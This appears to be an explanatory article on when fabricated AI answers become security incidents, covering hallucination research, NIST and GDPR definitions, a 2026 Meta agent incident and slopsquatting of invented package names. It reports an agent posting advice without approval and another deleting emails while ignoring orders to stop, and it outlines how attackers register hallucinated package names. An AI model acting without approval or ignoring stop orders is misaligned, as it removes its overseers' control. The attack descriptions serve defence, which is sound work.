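# When a Fabricated AI Answer Counts as a Security Incident

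## Fabricated answers, security incidents and disclosure

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes confidently state things that are false or unsupported. Most people call this *hallucination*, though it is also known as *confabulation* or *fabrication*. Often the error is minor, such as a wrong date that somebody notices and corrects, but models also invent passwords, company policies, software packages and crimes. An organisation whose chatbot has done this must decide whether it has an ordinary bug or a security incident, and whether it owes anyone outside an explanation. The same false sentence can be harmless in one company and start a breach in another, so the decision requires definitions and some understanding of how false answers cause harm.

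### Why the false answer comes out so specific

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for first author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Models fabricate answers partly because of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns the statistical patterns of a huge body of text. Spelling and grammar recur throughout that text, so models rarely get them wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, since a person's name gives no clue to the date. Kalai and colleagues turn this intuition into a theorem by using the model as a true-or-false classifier. A sentence counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and the classifier's error rate is measured on a mixture of half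 true sentences and half random errors. The rate at which the model itself produces errors is at least roughly twice the classifier's error rate. (The exact bound subtracts two terms, which are small when the model's probabilities are well calibrated and wrong answers vastly outnumber right ones, as with the 364 wrong dates for a birthday.) So a model that cannot separate true dates from false ones will produce false ones, even if its training text contains no mistakes. If 20 percent of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong when pretraining ends.

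That explains the error, but not why a model flatly answers "15 June" when it could say "I don't know". The proposed explanation is how developers score their models. Most tests, like many school exams, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. The guess also has to be precise, because "sometime in autumn" earns nothing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published in *Nature* (2026), keeps both parts of the explanation. False answers are still not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out.

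*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten small models just before the first word of a reply. It compared the score of the most likely opening for an answer with that of the most likely opening for a reply such as "I don't know". The gap between the two scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance in every test, so the models carry information that a question has no answer. Yet on average they leaned towards answering 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 percent for the best model to 41 percent for the worst. The parts of the network that push towards abstaining act later than those that push towards answering, and often too weakly to prevent an answer.

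The wording of a question also affects how often a model fabricates an answer. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested a set of open models on terms and entities that do not exist. The models made something up 33.4 percent of the time when asked what the thing meant, and 16.2 percent when asked whether it existed. Results varied widely by model (Gemma 3 went wrong in 73.3 percent of cases, Llama 3.1 8B in 7.3 percent), and the models are not the newest, so these rates will not carry over to current products. The gap between the two kinds of question is more useful. "What is the administrator password?" is the riskier kind, because its wording implies that there is an answer.

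### Confabulations, leaks, stale facts and lies

Suppose a caller asks a company's chatbot for the finance director's mobile number and gets one. If the chatbot made the number up, the answer is a confabulation. If it copied the number from a staff directory and the caller has no right to it, the answer is a leak, meaning an output that reveals real information from training data, the prompt or a connected system to someone not entitled to it. If the director has since changed her number, the answer is out of date, though it can also be a leak if the old number was private. If someone at the company set the chatbot up to give callers a wrong number, that person has lied to them.

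The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also separates falsehoods by intent. Its generative AI profile, part of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), treats unintended falsehood as misinformation and confabulation as one source of it. Disinformation requires an actor who means to deceive or cause harm. Nguyen and colleagues call confabulation a failure of control rather than of knowledge, since the circuit they found shows that the model carries a signal that the question is unanswerable and answers anyway. That seems a better reading than calling every confabulation a lie, because weak control over answering is not evidence of an aim to deceive.

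The practical difficulty is that all four phone numbers look alike on the screen. Asking again helps a little. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* sets out a narrower sense of "confabulation" that some researchers use: an answer given without the knowledge to support it, and liable to change arbitrarily when the question is repeated. Five different numbers in five attempts suggest that the model is inventing them, but the same number five times is much weaker evidence that the number is real, because models can repeat their inventions. Somebody still has to check by ringing the number or looking in the directory.

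### Security incidents and personal data breaches

Security professionals classify damage as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can access it, so a thief who copies the payroll file breaches it. Integrity means that nobody improperly changes information or systems. An intruder who replaces the bank details on a supplier's record violates it. Availability means that people can use systems and data when they need them, which ransomware prevents when it locks a hospital out of its patient files.

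NIST's glossary defines a *security incident* as an occurrence that "actually or potentially jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or the information in it. An occurrence also qualifies if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies.

European law has a narrower term, "personal data breach". Article 4(12) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines it as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of it or access to it. The Luxembourg government's *Personal data breach* page on Guichet.lu groups these outcomes under the same three headings: confidentiality (disclosure and access), integrity (alteration) and availability (destruction and loss of access).

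On the ordinary reading, the invented phone number is not a security incident, because nobody has read, changed or lost any data and the director's real number is as private as it was before. The GDPR gives the same result. An invented number attached to her name may well be personal data, since the definition covers "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person" and does not require the information to be true. But a personal data breach requires a failure of security, and the legal commentary *Personal Data Breach (Article 4(12) GDPR)* states that unlawful processing without a security incident falls outside the term. A company can therefore break other GDPR rules by making a false statement about someone without having a personal data breach.

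A chatbot's habit of inventing phone numbers is better described as a hazard, a condition that could plausibly lead to harm. It makes sense to reserve "incident" for an occurrence that bears on an actual system or record. The word "potentially" in the definition could be read to cover the habit, because a chatbot that invents phone numbers could later invent something that endangers the company's systems. But that reading would make every flaw in every program an incident. NIST's glossary also lists a stricter definition under "computer security incident", which replaces "potentially" with "imminently".

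The clause on policies in NIST's definition of an incident is harder to dismiss. If a company's security policy forbids its chatbot to output anything in the form of a credential, an invented password violates that policy and counts as an incident, even though it doesn't unlock anything. A false summary displayed on a screen doesn't alter any record, but it can compromise integrity later if software saves it over the correct one.

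An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system is implicated in harm. The term is distinct from *security incident* and generally broader. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that definitions differ on whether near harm counts.

### How a false answer does harm

A fabricated answer seems to lead to a security incident most often when someone acts on it. NIST says the risk of confabulation comes from users who believe false content and then use it or pass it on. It gives the example of a confabulated summary of patient records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. An AI agent, which is a model with access to tools, can also act on a false statement from another model by running a command based on it.

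An attacker can also make a fabricated answer come true by creating what the assistant invented. Coding assistants sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports that between 3.6 and 5 percent of the package mentions from five recent models were invented. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, describes the attack in *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*. Attackers query popular assistants to find invented names that keep coming up, publish malicious code under those names, and wait for developers to install it. This is called *slopsquatting*.

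A fabricated answer can also match something real by chance, as when an invented phone number belongs to a stranger. A definition of confabulation therefore has to include statements *without basis* as well as false ones. NIST's definition covers "erroneous or false content", along with output that diverges from the prompt or contradicts an earlier statement in the same context, but a groundless guess that happens to be right may be none of these. The chance of a match is negligible for long random strings but higher for passwords that people make up, because people tend to choose predictable passwords, and models tend to generate probable text.

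### A chatbot that states a password

Imagine a firm with an internal helpdesk chatbot. An employee asks for the administrator password of the backup server, and the chatbot answers "Backup-Admin-26".

In the first version, the security team tries the string, with permission, on the backup server and every other system where it might plausibly work, and it fails everywhere. The answer is a confabulation, which is not an incident unless the firm's policy says otherwise. The team should still record it and stop the chatbot from answering such questions. However, if the employee has already typed the string into the login page six times and locked the administrator out, the false answer has caused a minor availability problem.

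In the second version, the password the chatbot gives opens a live account, which puts confidentiality in jeopardy. In the first hour, the team's response is much the same whatever the password's source. The team changes the password, finds out who saw the answer and checks the login records. It then needs to trace the source to understand how far the problem extends. If the chatbot took the password from a document it can search, this is a leak; other secrets in the same store may be exposed, and other employees may have received the same answer. If the password doesn't turn up in the documents or the prompt, the model may have learned it in training or produced it by chance. A chance match would show that the password was guessable. All of these cases meet NIST's definition of an incident. Whether there is also a personal data breach depends on what data the account gives access to and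 whether anyone unauthorized accessed it.

The third version starts like the first. On Monday the team tests the string, finds that it doesn't work on any system, and closes the ticket. On Tuesday an employee setting up a replacement server rereads the chat, mistakes "Backup-Admin-26" for the company standard, and sets it as the real password. The chatbot has revealed nothing and no attacker is involved, but a working administrator password is now in a chat log, and the chatbot may well give the same string to the next person who asks. The incident begins on Tuesday, although the output hasn't changed since Monday. Monday's test was correct at the time but no longer shows that the string is harmless. It would have been safer to treat the string as compromised from the start and ban its use on any system.

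### Who might need to know

Disclosure means telling someone outside the team involved, and it is justified largely by what that person can do with the information. An affected person can change a reused password, watch a bank account, demand a correction or see a lawyer. A regulator can investigate, order changes and notice the same fault at several companies. Under the GDPR, an organization may have to notify both the data protection authority and the people affected by a breach, subject to thresholds and deadlines. A court that learns of a false statement in its record can strike it out and reconsider any ruling that relied on it.

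The vendor is usually the *provider*, the company that develops and supplies the AI system. The *deployer* uses the system in its own work or service. A provider can repair a fault for all its customers at once, but only if it learns of the fault. Automated monitoring will not catch everything. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Members of the public who learn of a fabricated answer can check whether they received the same one and stop relying on it. Some public databases of AI incidents accept reports from anyone.

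If a fabricated password opens nothing, a note to the vendor is probably enough. Warning every employee or customer would lead people to change passwords that were never at risk. If the password opens an account that holds customer records, and the login history shows an unexplained login, disclosure extends to the affected customers and the regulator.

### How NIST and OWASP classify the risk

NIST's profile lists twelve risks of generative AI, with separate entries for confabulation, data privacy (which covers leaks) and information security (which covers attacks that AI makes easier and attacks on AI systems). In a footnote, NIST suggests one way to group the twelve, with confabulation under technical malfunction and information security under misuse by humans. A reader who went by the headings alone would classify an invented password as a quality problem. NIST says some risks cut across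 the groups, but leaves each organisation to work out when a malfunction has become a security matter.

OWASP lists false output as a security risk. Its 2025 entry, *Misinformation*, says hallucination is a major cause and security breaches are a possible result. In one of the entry's two scenarios, which involves no attacker, a medical chatbot gives poor information, patients are harmed and the company loses in court. Leaks have a separate entry, *Sensitive Information Disclosure*. Misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh in the edition that OWASP (2026) published in August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the entry now covers information credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action.

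Misinformation rose in the ranking because of incident data. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that OWASP checked its vote of practitioners against 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify, and gave the vote three-quarters of the weight. Misinformation ranked near the top in the incident data but near the bottom in the vote, the widest gap on the list. Some of that gap may be an artefact. OWASP argues that the data understate prompt injection (hostile or accidental input that changes a model's behaviour) because teams defend against it heavily, and by the same reasoning they would overstate risks that few teams defend against. The category also includes errors from biased data and ambiguous prompts, so the figures don't show how many confabulations ended as security incidents. They do suggest that security teams have been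 underrating false output. OWASP's explanation is that more of this output now feeds directly into decisions and tool calls, where an error can lead to a wrong action.

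## Wrong advice from an AI agent that exposed data at Meta

In March 2026, an employee at Meta followed technical advice that an AI agent had posted on an internal forum. The advice was wrong, and following it gave engineers access for about two hours to company and user data they had no permission to see. No attacker was involved, and the agent's reply did not itself reveal any data.

### From a forum question to open data

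The Information, a technology news site, broke the story on 18 March. Its reporter, Jyoti Mann, had seen internal Meta communications and an incident report, and she dated the event to the previous week.

The incident began when a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, called the agent "similar in nature to OpenClaw", an open-source agent that can take actions on a user's behalf, such as sorting an inbox. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), the reply was meant only for the engineer, but the agent posted it on the forum without the engineer's approval.

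An employee then did what the reply recommended. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* and Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent*, which both summarise The Information's reporting, identify this person as the one who had asked the question. The change set off a chain of effects, the steps of which nobody has published, that gave some engineers access to systems outside their permissions. According to Engadget, Meta also blamed other issues in its internal report, but these are not public. Most accounts put the exposure at nearly two hours, though ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* gives "over two hours".

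### What "Sev 1" means

Meta's engineers call an internal incident a SEV and give it a numbered level, with lower numbers for worse incidents. They rated this one Sev 1, the second-highest level. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) describes only three levels, with SEV1 at the top for events such as the outage of a whole product or data centre. Meta has apparently added a higher level since then, so a Sev 1 in 2026 may not be as serious as a SEV1 was in 2018.

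The examples on the older scale are all outages and other service failures, so they don't show how Meta grades a data exposure. On that scale, a level marked the worst point of an incident, and engineers never lowered it as they fixed the problem. If that rule still holds, the March event's Sev 1 rating is compatible with a later finding that nobody misused the data. The rating doesn't show how many engineers had access to the data or how many records they could access.

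Meta probably has records of much of this. hamy.xyz's *How Meta runs blameless Post-mortems at scale* (2024), by an engineer who ran more than 50 incidents (SEVs) at Instagram, describes the usual procedure. Staff open an entry in a dedicated tool, deal with the problem, and then write up the impact, the root cause and a timeline of when the incident started, was detected, reached the right team and was contained. The worst incidents go to a review meeting, and some of these meetings specialise in privacy.

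### What Meta confirmed and what remains unclear

Meta confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled". *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) reports that Meta also said the data did not leave the company. Neither statement rules out that an engineer opened a file without permission during those two hours. Engadget cites an unnamed source for the stronger claim that there was no evidence of anyone taking advantage of the access, while The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* attributes that claim to Meta's spokesperson. How reliable the claim is depends on how completely Meta logs access to those systems and whether anyone checked the logs, and Meta has not published either detail.

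Accounts also differ on whether the agent did anything beyond posting. Clayton told The Verge that the agent took "no action aside from providing a response to a question". But *Meta grapples with rogue AI after massive internal data leak* says the agent replied and also took "unauthorized actions", and that its advice then led to a misconfiguration. That article credits The Information, whose opening paragraph refers to an agent "taking action without approval", but whose opening account describes only one such action, the forum post. Most likely, the post was the only unapproved action, and a retelling counted it twice. Clayton had an obvious interest in minimizing the agent's role, but the account drawn from internal documents fits what he said.

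Knowles doesn't mention the forum and says an engineer asked the agent a routine question directly. The forum version is better supported because it comes from someone who had read the incident report.

Meta has not released the agent's reply, which is the biggest gap in the public record. Landymore, in *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, calls the event partly a case of "AI hallucination". That may be right, but nobody outside the company can tell. The agent could have made up a procedure, repeated an outdated internal help page, or recommended a procedure that works on a different system. All three would be inaccurate, but only the first is clearly a confabulation.

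The outcome weakly suggests that at least part of the agent's reply described something real, because a command that doesn't exist usually produces only an error message, whereas this advice changed who could see what data. The mistake may have been in what the agent claimed, or failed to mention, about the consequences.

### If a colleague had given the same advice

Clayton's defence, as The Verge paraphrases it, was that the agent only posted inaccurate technical advice, which a human could also have done. The comparison holds on whether the exposure was a security incident. If a colleague had posted the same reply and the employee had followed it, the same engineers would have been able to open the same data for the same two hours. NIST's definition of a security incident doesn't depend on who wrote the advice, so Meta would have had the same incident, presumably with the same rating.

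Suppose the reply had been entirely accurate and had solved the employee's technical problem, but had not mentioned that the fix would open sensitive data to other engineers. The exposure would have been the same. The event was a security incident because access changed, and a false statement is only one of the things that can lead someone to make such a change.

The reply's falsity does help explain the incident, since the employee would presumably not have gone ahead if it had described the effects correctly. *Large Scale Studies* borrows a definition of a root cause as an event without which the failure would not have happened. An incident can have several root causes, and Facebook's engineers counted such incidents under several headings. By that definition, the wrong advice and the decision to follow it without checking were both root causes. Whatever allowed one employee's change to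 open so much data was very probably another, and it may be among the additional issues in Meta's report.

The unapproved posting is a less certain candidate. If the agent had waited for approval, the engineer running it might have spotted the error. But The Verge points out that it isn't clear whether the engineer meant to post the answer anyway. If so, asking for approval might only have delayed the same advice by a few minutes.

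### Who was to blame

Clayton said the employee knew the reply came from a bot, citing a footer that identified it as automated and the employee's own comment in the thread. He said the incident would not have happened "had the engineer that acted on that known better, or did other checks". Landymore reads this as shifting the blame to human error.

That reading seems fair, and the statement is somewhat at odds with how Meta's engineers have described their incident reviews. In *Fail at Scale*, an article from 2015, when he led a Facebook infrastructure team, Maurer wrote that reviews there aimed to find out what had allowed a mistake and to put safeguards in place, not to assign blame. He added that nobody had lost a job because an incident they caused came under review.

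Clayton is still partly right. Anyone making a change that could affect access to sensitive data should check it first, whoever suggested it, and an employee who ran an untested command from a colleague would also deserve some criticism. But the footer supports his argument less than he suggests. It warns that the reply might be wrong but can't identify which step is wrong, and a company that gives its staff an agent for technical questions presumably expects them to use some of the answers.

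A human adviser would also have shared the responsibility. The employee could have asked whether the colleague had tested the fix, and a colleague with a reputation to protect would have had a reason to test it or admit they hadn't. According to The Verge, too, a person might have tested further and used fuller judgement before sharing the answer. An agent has no job or reputation to lose, so its share of the responsibility passes to the people who built it and allowed it to post, and Clayton's statement left them out.

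### What would have prevented it

Comparing the agent to a human adviser is least helpful for prevention. Somebody can correct a colleague who gives bad advice, but an agent that many employees use may give the same bad advice to several of them, so Meta would need to search for similar replies and warn anyone who had followed one. The fix also depends on the source of the error. Meta can correct an outdated help page that the agent repeated, but if the agent invented the procedure, Meta has to change the agent, for example by making it link each recommended step to current documentation.

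Approval before posting is another possible safeguard, though an instruction to the agent may not be enough to secure it. A month earlier Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her inbox and to confirm with her before acting. It deleted emails anyway and ignored her orders to stop. According to *Meta grapples with rogue AI*, technical experts suspect that the agent had compressed its record of a long session and lost the instruction in the process. A technical block, under which the forum rejects any post from an agent until a person releases it, would not depend on the agent's memory. (It is not public whether anyone had told the agent in the March incident to ask first, or whether the engineer had simply never told it to post.)

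Much of the advice that security companies offered after the incident would not have addressed the problem. Cynthia Lee of the access-management firm Delinea, quoted by Knowles, called for "least privilege", meaning that an agent should have only the access its task requires. This is sensible in general, but this agent apparently needed only the ability to post on a forum to cause harm. Nik Kairinos of RAIDS AI, an AI safety platform, described the mechanism better when he told ITPro that the agent "just needed a human to trust its output". Gidi Cohen of Bonfy.AI, which sells a product for inspecting agents' output before it reaches anyone, recommended such inspection and said it would have prevented or at least reduced the exposure. Without the text of the agent's reply, nobody can say whether a filter would have flagged it as dangerous.

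Checks on the change itself look more promising, because they work the same way whether the bad idea came from an agent, a colleague or the employee's own misunderstanding. Maurer lists several that Facebook was already using in 2015: software that validates a new configuration, a trial on a small number of servers, and an easy way to undo the change. These might not have caught the March error, because the trial he describes looks for crashes and other visible faults, and a system can run normally while showing data to too many people. A useful check would have to compare who can see the data before and after the change, and block any change that widens access until a second person approves it.

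Meta has automated review that looks for some security problems. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RADAR that approves low-risk code changes without waiting for a human reviewer. A language model reads each change that reaches that stage, and signs of a vulnerability, such as a way around a login, rule out automatic approval. RADAR also sorts changes by whether a person or a bot wrote them. A change that an employee types in on an agent's advice would presumably count as the employee's own work, so the agent's part would go unrecorded. RADAR is stricter with changes written by people. By default, only the 5 percent with the lowest risk scores qualify, compared with 20 percent for most AI-generated changes and 50 percent for changes from AI tools with a good record.

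It is unknown whether the March change passed through RADAR or any other review, but human reviewers at Meta were short of time. Adams and colleagues report that code changes per developer rose by 51 percent in a year, mostly because of AI agents, while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell.

### Who found out, and when

Inside Meta, the Sev 1 alert notified the people who had to deal with the incident. The public learned of it about a week later, and only because The Information had obtained internal documents. Meta then confirmed it and answered questions from other outlets. Press accounts mention no earlier company announcement and no notice to a regulator or to the users whose data had been exposed. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* and the OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) both rely on news coverage, and the database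 lists the date of the news, 18 March, as the date of the incident. When another Meta model broke into an outside company's service during a security test that summer, Meta issued a statement and promised a report, according to *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026).

An earlier case at Meta, which did not involve AI, shows that finding no evidence of misuse may not settle whether an exposure counts as a breach. In 2019 the company found that it had stored some users' passwords in readable form on its internal systems. Outsiders could not access them, and a spokesperson said there was "no evidence that these passwords were abused or accessed improperly" (The Irish Times, *Facebook owner Meta fined €91m by Irish Data Protection Commission*, 2024). Meta told the regulator about the passwords in March 2019 and published a notice. The Irish Data Protection Commission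 (2024) nevertheless treated the matter as a personal data breach and fined Meta €91 million, in part for failing to notify and document the breach as the GDPR requires.

The two cases differ, and whether Meta was obliged to notify anyone in March 2026 depends on facts it has not published, including whose data was exposed. Users could have done little with a warning if no one had looked at their records. But a regulator could have asked for the access logs and checked whether anyone had looked at them.

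## Invented software packages that attackers can register

Unlike the wrong advice at Meta, which caused damage without an attacker, slopsquatting requires one, because an invented package can do nothing until someone registers its name.

### How an invented name becomes an attack

Most programs rely on packages, which are bundles of code that other people have written and shared. Programmers download them from public registries, chiefly PyPI for the Python language and npm for JavaScript, which together list about five million names. A single command downloads and installs a package, and its code can run during installation or when a program first loads it. Anyone with an email address can publish on either registry and can generally claim any name not already taken. Neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload.

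Attackers exploited wrong package names long before language models could write code. In typosquatting, they register a misspelling of a popular package's name and wait for someone to type it by mistake. In dependency confusion, which the researcher Alex Birsan described in 2021, they publish a package under a name that a company uses only internally, and the company's tools fetch the public package instead. In slopsquatting, they register a package name that a language model has invented. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits the term to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

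The attack works only if the model gives the same false package name again, but the attacker doesn't have to contact the victim or tamper with the model. If nobody has registered the name, the install command fails with an error and the programmer looks for something else.

### How often models invent packages

The usual baseline is a 2025 study by Joseph Spracklen and colleagues, which tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. In 576,000 code samples, commercial models invented 5.2 percent of the packages they named and open models 21.7 percent. The team collected 205,474 different invented names. These figures are now out of date, though people still quote them as current. *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) takes its title from the study's overall figure of 19.7 percent.

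In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, independent researcher Aleksandr Churilov repeated the experiment on five newer models. In April 2026 he gave each model the 39,969 programming questions that Spracklen's team had used. About half came from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and half from a language model, and both sets were split between Python and JavaScript. He collected 199,840 answers, with five missing.

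Earlier versions of Churilov's paper compared package names with lists from 2025, so they missed packages published since. They also counted some correct code as wrong, because a Python program can load a package under a different name from the one used to install it. For example, "import cv2" loads a package called opencv-python. The November 2026 version corrects both errors and replaces all the earlier figures. It checks each name against the live registries by two methods per registry, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counts a name as absent only if all four checks agree. Every model's rate fell by about a fifth.

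| Model | Package mentions that were invented | Answers per 1,000 with an invented package | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 23.4 | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 27.5 | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 33.9 | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 26.6 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 21.5 | 31.5% |

The 3.6 to 5 percent quoted earlier is the rate per package mention. The rate per answer is 2.2 to 3.4 percent. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per mention but the lowest per answer, mainly because it declined almost a third of the questions or returned no usable code, and a refusal can't contain an invented package. Among the answers it completed, about 3.1 percent contained one. Churilov had set this model to its minimum reasoning effort to save money, which may have affected its rates both per mention and per answer.

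Across the five models, between 39 and 59 of every 1,000 Python answers contained an invented package, compared with 6 to 11 for JavaScript.

Repetition matters more to an attacker than the average rate. Churilov found 2,282 different invented names, and all five models produced 104 of them. Those 104 names, under 5 percent of the total, account for 42 percent of the invented mentions (2,699 of 6,363). He suggests that the models may have learned the same informal names from the same tutorials, or may be extending the same naming conventions too far. If one provider trains its model to stop inventing these names, the other models can still produce them.

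Attackers can't register some of the 104 names. Four npm names use a prefix that belongs to an organisation, so outsiders can't register them. PyPI bans some names and treats certain spellings as identical. PyPI's security team reviewed Churilov's earlier, longer list and found that outsiders could still register 41 of the Python names. Nobody has repeated that count for the corrected list.

The results also depend on the choice of models and questions. Churilov tested models released up to March 2026 but left out the small open ones that many programmers run on their own computers. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested one of those, Llama 3.1 8B, on 300 Python requests, allowing it one retry. It always produced code free of suspect packages for the data-engineering tasks, but failed to do so for 73 percent of one set of prompts designed to provoke an invention. The security company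 TrendAI found that coding agents with step-by-step reasoning and live web search invented packages about half as often. Churilov's models answered without search, so his rates may be too high for agents that look things up. His rates may also be too low, because the questions have been public since January 2025 and the models could have seen them in training.

### How often someone registers an invented name

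A mistake by Churilov produced some of the best evidence on what happens to these names. On 29 April 2026 he sent his list of shared names privately to PyPI and to Socket, a security company. The next day he accidentally published it alongside his code. He noticed in July but didn't fully remove it until November, and one copy made by a stranger is still online.

He then used the accident as a natural experiment. If publishing a list of invented names helps attackers, people should have registered the published names more often than similar unpublished ones. The most similar unpublished names were those that four of the five models had invented. In the main test, people had registered none of 87 published names and 2 of 101 unpublished ones. Across the whole collection, they had registered 1 of 104 published names and 24 of 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1 percent of each in roughly six months.

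This is only partly reassuring. The main test's 95 percent interval includes increases of up to 2.5 percentage points, which would be large compared with a rate of about 1 percent. Exposure was also slight, since the archived copy had only 20 downloads. A list that circulated among criminals might have a different effect.

Most of the 25 registrations may be innocent, since researchers and defenders also reserve names. The one published name leads to an empty package. Of the other 24, one is a placeholder that its owner describes as a reservation, and one carried malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the remaining 22.

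The models also suggested at least 23 packages that had contained malware, which the registries removed before the experiment began. It isn't clear that the models made these names up. They may have learned them from web pages written while the packages existed, in which case the advice was out of date.

### The numbers for 1,000 coding answers

Suppose a company's programmers receive 1,000 coding answers like those in the study. At the pooled rate for the five models, those answers would contain about 32 mentions of invented packages. Multiplying 32 by 1.1 percent, the share of names that somebody registered, is not a valid way to estimate how many of those mentions are dangerous. The result, 0.35, or about one dangerous mention in every 2,900 answers, could be much too high or much too low.

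The main problem is that the 32 mentions leave out the dangerous answers, which the calculation is supposed to count. Churilov counts a name as invented only if no such package existed when the model gave its answer, so none of the 32 mentions could have led anyone to install a package at that moment. If a stranger registers one of the names in June and a model suggests it again in July, the July answer is dangerous, but the study would not count the name as invented because the package now exists.

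The two rates also count different things, because the 32 are mentions and the 1.1 percent is a share of distinct names. Some names come up far more often than others. Suppose one name appears 40 times in 100 invented mentions and 60 others appear once each. An attacker who registers one name has claimed under 2 percent of the names, but that could cover 40 percent of the mentions or only 1 percent. Attackers would presumably choose the common names. If someone registered all 104 shared names, and models kept suggesting them at the same rate, 13 to 14 mentions per 1,000 answers would lead to that person's packages. That is nearly 40 times the figure from the multiplication, though the registries' rules would block some of those names.

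*Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) found a similar concentration in invented names for "skills", files of instructions that people add to an AI agent. In one experiment, the 500 names most useful to an attacker accounted for 57 percent of the invented recommendations.

Even a correct count of registered names would not be a count of attacks, since a package may be harmless and a programmer may not install it. A company needs to know what share of answers recommend a package that is malicious at that moment, and neither of Churilov's rates measures this. Raj and Sahu come a little closer, finding that about half of the suspect packages their detector flagged already existed on PyPI. This doesn't mean that half were malicious, because the detector relies heavily on how many maintainers a package has and whether it links to a code repository, and the flagged names include at least one that belongs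 to a real Mozilla project. But the result does show why checking that a package exists is a poor safety test, since an attack only works once the attacker has registered the package.

### The spread of react-codeshift

On 14 January 2026, Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered an npm package called react-codeshift. Nobody had published a package by that name before, yet 237 repositories (project folders) on the code-sharing site GitHub contained instructions to run it. Eriksen explains in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that the name looks like a blend of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

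He traced it to a single upload in October 2025, a batch of 47 skills that a language model had written and, as far as he could tell, no human had reviewed. At least two contained the invented command. Other people copied the whole collection, mostly without changing it. One user put it into more than 30 repositories, and someone translated it into Japanese. An agent that loaded a skill containing the command would now find the false name already written out, so no model had to invent it again.

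Eriksen's package, react-codeshift, was empty. It had about 74 downloads on the first day, which he attributes to the automatic systems that copy and scan everything new on npm. Such traffic normally stops after a day, but the package kept getting one to four downloads a day. Eriksen says these came from AI agents following the skills. That is the most likely explanation, although some could have come from people who copied the command. None of the repositories was a major project, and nobody was harmed.

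In an earlier case, in early 2024, Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security noticed that models kept recommending a Python package that did not exist, called huggingface-cli, and he published an empty package under that name. According to Durnas in *What is Slopsquatting*, it had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and Alibaba had copied the install command into the instructions for one of its projects.

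An agent can also invent the address of a whole code repository. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, call the attack that exploits this "HalluSquatting". Models gave false addresses in up to 85 percent of tests that asked for real repositories by name, and in up to 100 percent of tests that asked for skills. These are worst-case figures, not averages, and neither covers packages on PyPI or npm, so they don't contradict Churilov's much lower rates. The danger is more immediate because an agent may fetch the material and act on instructions inside it before a person reads any of it. Several widely used agents did so in the team's tests. The researchers told the affected vendors before publishing and withheld details that attackers could copy.

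### Whether attackers have really used invented names

The placeholders show that people and agents will install a package that a model invented. A malicious package that demonstrably spread this way is much harder to find.

The best-known possible case is PhantomRaven, a campaign of 126 npm packages that Koi Security discovered in October 2025. The packages had more than 86,000 downloads in total. Each looked almost empty, but installing it fetched code from an outside server, and that code collected information about the programmer's computer. Koi Security says the attackers chose the names to exploit hallucinations and that some victims had followed AI recommendations. Its report doesn't include an AI answer recommending any of the packages or an account from a victim. The evidence is the names, such as unused-imports, which resembles the real package eslint-plugin-unused-imports.

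A model might well shorten the name like that, but a person might too. In *The Return of PhantomRaven*, Misal and Raj (2026) report finding 88 more packages from the same source and also call the strategy slopsquatting. But they describe many of the names as a bet that developers would leave off a prefix when typing, which is a human error. Other names imitate the private packages of a company called Storylane, which looks like dependency confusion. The list seems to fit all three methods, so the names alone can't show which one worked.

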